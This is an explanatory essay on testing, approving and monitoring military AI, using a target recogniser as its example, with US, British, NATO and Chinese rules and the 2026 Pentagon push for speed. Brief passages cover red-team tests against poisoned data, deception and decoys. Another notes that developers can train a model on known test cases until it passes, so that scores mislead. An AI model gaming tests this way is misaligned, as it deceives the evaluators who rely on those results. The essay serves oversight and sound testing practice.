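An assurance case can look complete and still be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case (an assurance case about safety). Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. It therefore makes sense to assign someone outside the programme to look for flaws in the case, starting with the last column of the table.

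### The decisions open to an authority

The authority can approve the system, restrict it to certain conditions, require a human check, or send it back, and it can decide differently for different conditions. For this recogniser, the evidence supports approval with an analyst's check at 800 metres and above. At 700 metres the sample was too small, so the authority could ask for about 70 more pictures, which might be enough to decide. At 500 metres the recogniser clearly failed, so the authority should forbid its use there or send it back for more training.

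A restriction works only if the crew can tell when it applies and the enemy can't get round it. Crews can follow a visibility limit because they can measure visibility, but they can't follow an order to use the recogniser only where there are no decoys, because a good decoy looks like a launcher. For decoys, the authority has to require a second kind of evidence, such as engine heat, or accept the failure rate.

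Human checks take staff time. At 30 seconds a label, one analyst needs a little over eight hours to check 1,000 labels. If the number rises to 5,000 and there is still only one analyst, each label gets six seconds in the same shift, and the result of the crew trial no longer applies. The approval should set a maximum number of labels per analyst per shift and state what happens to any labels above that limit.

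The authority also has to consider what the unit would use instead of the system. If analysts working alone mislabel 5 per cent of vehicles, rejecting a system that mislabels 2.5 per cent could do harm. If the analysts mislabel only 1 per cent but find half as many launchers as the system does, the authority has to judge whether the extra launchers are worth the extra mistakes.

A system sent back to its developer should come with a specific test to pass, such as "at least 80 per cent right on 300 new pictures of snow-covered vehicles, at 95 per cent confidence". A vague requirement such as "improve performance in snow" invites a later argument over whether the system has met it.

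### What American rules require

According to slides on the test guidebooks from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, instructions and manuals state what a programme must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it. The Pentagon's two 2025 guidebooks on AI and autonomy, which contain much of the best official thinking on stress tests, are therefore advice. A programme manager can ignore their recommendations on red-teaming without breaking a rule, though doing so may be unwise.

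The US Defense Department's directives, instructions and manuals bind its staff, but its leaders can amend or waive them. Only Congress can change statutes, which rank above all of these. Under Title 10 of the US Code, a major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing.

The best-known directive, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If they change the software after initial operational testing, they must run regression tests, which check that the change has not broken anything that used to work.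 The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision added a working group and a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions.

The directive sets no pass marks or sample sizes, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it contains no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon also leaves out software that only recommends targets to a person, so the recogniser in the example would not need the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would close that gap. After the 2023 revision, Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and to limit its use of waivers.

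Three Department of Defense documents from December 2024 govern operational testing. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* sets the general rules. *DoD Manual 5000.100* covers test master plans and test strategies, which commit a programme to particular tests. *DoD Manual 5000.101* adds the requirements for AI.

Under Manual 5000.101, a test strategy must include a model card, a short document that describes what the model can do, where it falls short and how well it scored. The strategy must also name the measurements that testers will repeat after fielding and include a plan for detecting changes that call for more testing. Tests of how well the system survives attack must cover poisoned training data and attempts to deceive or copy the model. The Department of Defense excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI from the manual, so a vehicle that learned to drive by trial and reward, or a language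 model that drafts strike plans, falls under the general instruction but not these more specific requirements.

All of these rules seem to remain in force. In March 2026 the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) still listed the AI manual on its web page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, though a web page is weak evidence. The directive's status is less certain because in June the president ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending that summer, and no new version appears to have become public by early December.

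### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Part 1, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, is binding on the ministry's staff and applies to AI throughout defence, not only in weapons. It requires each major organisation to name a senior officer responsible for AI. British suppliers also have long experience of writing safety cases, which Defence Standard 00-56 requires of them. The American manual similarly tells testers to collect evidence and develop a rationale for the system's performance across its whole range of uses, but it does not require them to set out a claim and argue for it. A British official is therefore more likely than an American one to receive an argument rather than a set of test reports, though the format does not improve the evidence.

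NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021. Under the principle of reliability, each application should have a well-defined use, and testing for that use should continue throughout the application's life. A revised strategy in 2024 called for a shared testing network. But each country still approves its own weapons, so one ally's approval may not carry over to another. If a Dutch unit borrowed the recogniser and fitted it to a different camera, it would need new evidence for the third claim in the table, though it could reuse the list of known failures.

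Little is reliably known about how China's armed forces test AI. In a 2022 working paper for United Nations talks, China called some autonomous weapons unacceptable, including those that nobody can stop once they start and those that learn to act beyond what people expect. The paper contains no sample sizes, pass marks or rules for retesting. It was also a negotiating position, so it doesn't show whether Chinese testers are stricter or laxer than American ones.

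### The shift to speed in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Under it, the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, must arrange deliveries so that units can have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The department is to treat the ability to meet this deadline as a primary criterion when it buys models.

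The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

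The board can't cancel the operational testing that the law requires of major weapons programmes. It could waive parts of the directive, the instruction or the manuals, going by the strategy's wording. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders can't tell how often it has waived a test. The board has less to waive for language models, because the AI manual never covered them.

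The strategy also requires the department to measure how fast systems reach users, how much people use them and how they affect missions, but it doesn't include a failure rate. Usage is a poor substitute, since a crew that accepts every output without checking would score very well on it.

President Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), also puts speed first but gives testing a larger role. It makes assurance one of four pillars and defines robustness, which a stress test measures, as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The memorandum ordered standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October, and asked for plans for an AI test range if money is available. The methods go to two White House officials before any publication, and some may stay classified.

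In their essay on the Iran campaign, Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. This is mostly fair, since the memorandum specifies who must write the test methods but not who checks that a system has passed. They also say the memorandum sets the 30-day deadline for access to new models, but that deadline comes from the January strategy. The memorandum calls only for access "without delay". The department missed its own July date for the first demonstrations of its priority projects, and by mid-August it had made no statement about them.

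### Who is left to do the testing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the Pentagon's safeguards, in October 2026. It found that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. That month, the CDAO had filled three of its ten posts for Responsible AI, the department's term for its approach to safe and trustworthy systems. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that by April the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan.

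The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, officials in four parts of the department ran into problems they thought the council could have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). GAO recommended that the CDAO address the staff shortage and define the council's duties, and the department agreed.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. In three cases the respondents weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, and in four they said no requirements matched the department's own principles, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases out of 378 are too few to give a rate for the whole department, but they show that some systems may lack the monitoring that would reveal when their test results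 are out of date.

The CDAO's three staff members coordinate policy and don't run most tests, so the cuts to the operational test office affect testing more directly. In May 2025 Hegseth reduced that office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

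The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027, finished in June, would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. It would require the test office to ensure that the systems work against adaptive enemies and are robust enough to minimise failures. The draft would also create a repository of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which testers could use to design new stress tests. These provisions will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the final act. If they are, the Barrier Removal Board will no longer be able to waive the review, because it cannot waive requirements set by statute.

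### Whether to field sooner

People who take faults seriously can still favour fast deployment. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, argues that the department has used too little AI. Troops who wait for a recogniser keep working without it, and some may die as a result. Early use also reveals faults that laboratories miss, much as the water at Keyport exposed errors in the simulated tides. Slides from DOT&E (2024), the test office, predicted an advantage for whichever side can improve its software "most rapidly & reliably", but the strategy has kept only the emphasis on speed.

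Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers should have been removed sooner. But they object that a rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators will bypass a model they distrust. It can also lead to deaths, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show. Owen Daniels of CSET told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", since testing is how operators learn what a system can and can't do.

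A rough calculation shows when each side is right. Testing before fielding is worth the delay if

p × c × H > B × d

where p is the chance that the system has a serious fault, c is the chance that the test would find it, H is the harm the fault would do in service, B is the daily benefit of having the system, and d is the delay in days. Suppose p is 10 per cent, c is 60 per cent and the test takes 30 days. The test is then worthwhile if the fault would do more harm than 500 days of use would do good. Hardly any fault in a program that drafts leave forms is that serious. If a recogniser saves one life every ten days, the delay costs three lives, and the test pays for itself if the fault would kill more than 50 people.

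The formula assumes that users discover the fault only after it has done its harm. If they would notice it earlier, H is smaller and the case for early fielding is stronger. Users notice when a planner sends an aircraft to two places at once, but not when a recogniser misses a launcher, so months of use without a complaint are poor evidence that the recogniser rarely misses. Early fielding is most informative when someone checks a sample of the outputs against the truth.

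Much of the delay is also avoidable. An automated test can put thousands of prompts to a new language model overnight if the prompts, grading rules and secure computers are ready beforehand. Even a crew trial with 12,000 cases at 30 seconds each takes 100 hours, or five hours for each of 20 analysts. But 30 days is too short to wait for snow or to arrange an unplanned trial at sea. CNAS, a Washington think tank, also sees room to speed up live tests, and argues that test-safety rules should take account of the different risk to life when nobody is on board (CNAS, 2025).

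In December 2025, GAO criticised the department's test policies for not fully adopting practices such as involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and collecting users' feedback throughout, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). The 30-day target is achievable for some uses if the Pentagon pays for a permanent test staff and keeps the tests ready. The cuts to the test office make that harder.

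An authority can also release a system to one unit while testing continues. This reduces the harm a fault can do and still provides field experience. It works better for a supply-planning system than for an air-defence battery, where a single error can bring down an airliner.

### When evidence expires

Established test methods rely on results staying valid until someone declares a change, which is one of the eight assumptions that agents weaken. Even for a simple recogniser, the change may happen outside the software. The assurance case shows which supporting claim a change has undermined, and therefore which tests to repeat.

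| Change | Evidence that expires | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Accuracy, and the list of known failures | All stored tests, plus new cases |
| New camera, or new software in the old one | The match between test pictures and service | Accuracy on pictures from the new camera |
| New enemy decoys or paint | Failure rates against deception | Red-team tests with copies of the new decoys |
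| Less time or fewer analysts | The share of wrong labels that people stop | The crew trial, at the new pace |
| Months of memory stored by an agent | Results from runs with an empty memory | The same tasks with a copy of the current memory |

A new version of the model needs the most retesting, because training can change its behaviour on any input. Regression testing starts by rerunning every case the old version was given, especially those it failed. Suppose release 4 fails 100 of 1,000 stored cases and release 5 fails 88. Release 5 may have fixed 30 old errors and introduced 18 new ones. Crews have learned the failure list for release 4 and will not expect those 18. The authority might approve release 5 because it fails less often, but delay its use until trainers have updated the list.

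Stored tests also become less useful once developers know the cases, because they can train the model until it passes them. A perfect score then shows little about how the model handles new pictures. The manual's independent dataset guards against this because developers never see it. According to the manual, that dataset should become more comprehensive over time.

Commercial language models require constant retesting. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors on its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If each vendor released a model every four months, testers would face 24 new models a year. They could not test each one equally thoroughly for every use, so it would be sensible to run the automated tests on all of them and save the crew trials for models that will help choose targets.

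A supplier that hosts its own model can also change it without changing its name or version number. June's memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This approval will be of little use unless it triggers a retest of the modified system.

### Monitoring after fielding

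The manual requires testers to support the timely detection of data drift, a gradual change in the system's inputs. Software can check for drift by comparing, for example, the brightness, viewing angle or mix of vehicles in new pictures with those in the test set. Like the detectors of unfamiliar inputs described earlier, a drift alarm doesn't show whether the recogniser's answers are wrong, and an enemy's new decoy may not set it off.

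To measure accuracy itself, someone has to find out what was really on the ground. Most units cannot do that for every label, but they can check a random sample. Suppose a recogniser has a failure rate of 6 per cent, and each week analysts fully verify 100 randomly chosen labels and raise the alarm if 12 or more are wrong. If the failure rate stays the same, chance alone will set off the alarm in about one week in 60. If it doubles, the alarm has a 55 per cent chance of going off in any given week and a 79 per cent chance of going off within two weeks.

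Two weeks may be too long for a system that helps choose targets. Checking more labels shortens the wait. So does dividing the sample by condition, because averaging in summer results can hide a sharp rise in errors in snow. The sample must be random, because analysts who verify only the labels that look suspicious will miss errors in the labels that look plausible.

The authority should decide in advance what action to take when the alarm goes off. The manual requires each programme to set the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must also support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. For the recogniser, the rule might be that 12 errors in a week suspend its use for targeting, but not for sorting pictures for analysts to search.

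An approval can also have an end date, which forces a review even if no alarm sounds. Six months might suit a recogniser that looks for large fixed radars. The part of the approval that covers decoys might need renewing every month if the enemy builds new ones every few weeks.

Returning a system to an earlier version needs its own test. The earlier version may be unable to read files written by the newer one, and its old test results may no longer apply if a camera has been updated since. If an agent goes back to last month's software but keeps this month's memory, nobody has tested that combination. Before approving each update, testers can rehearse the switch back and save a copy of the old version with its memory and test results. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the contract has to guarantee that the old version will remain available.
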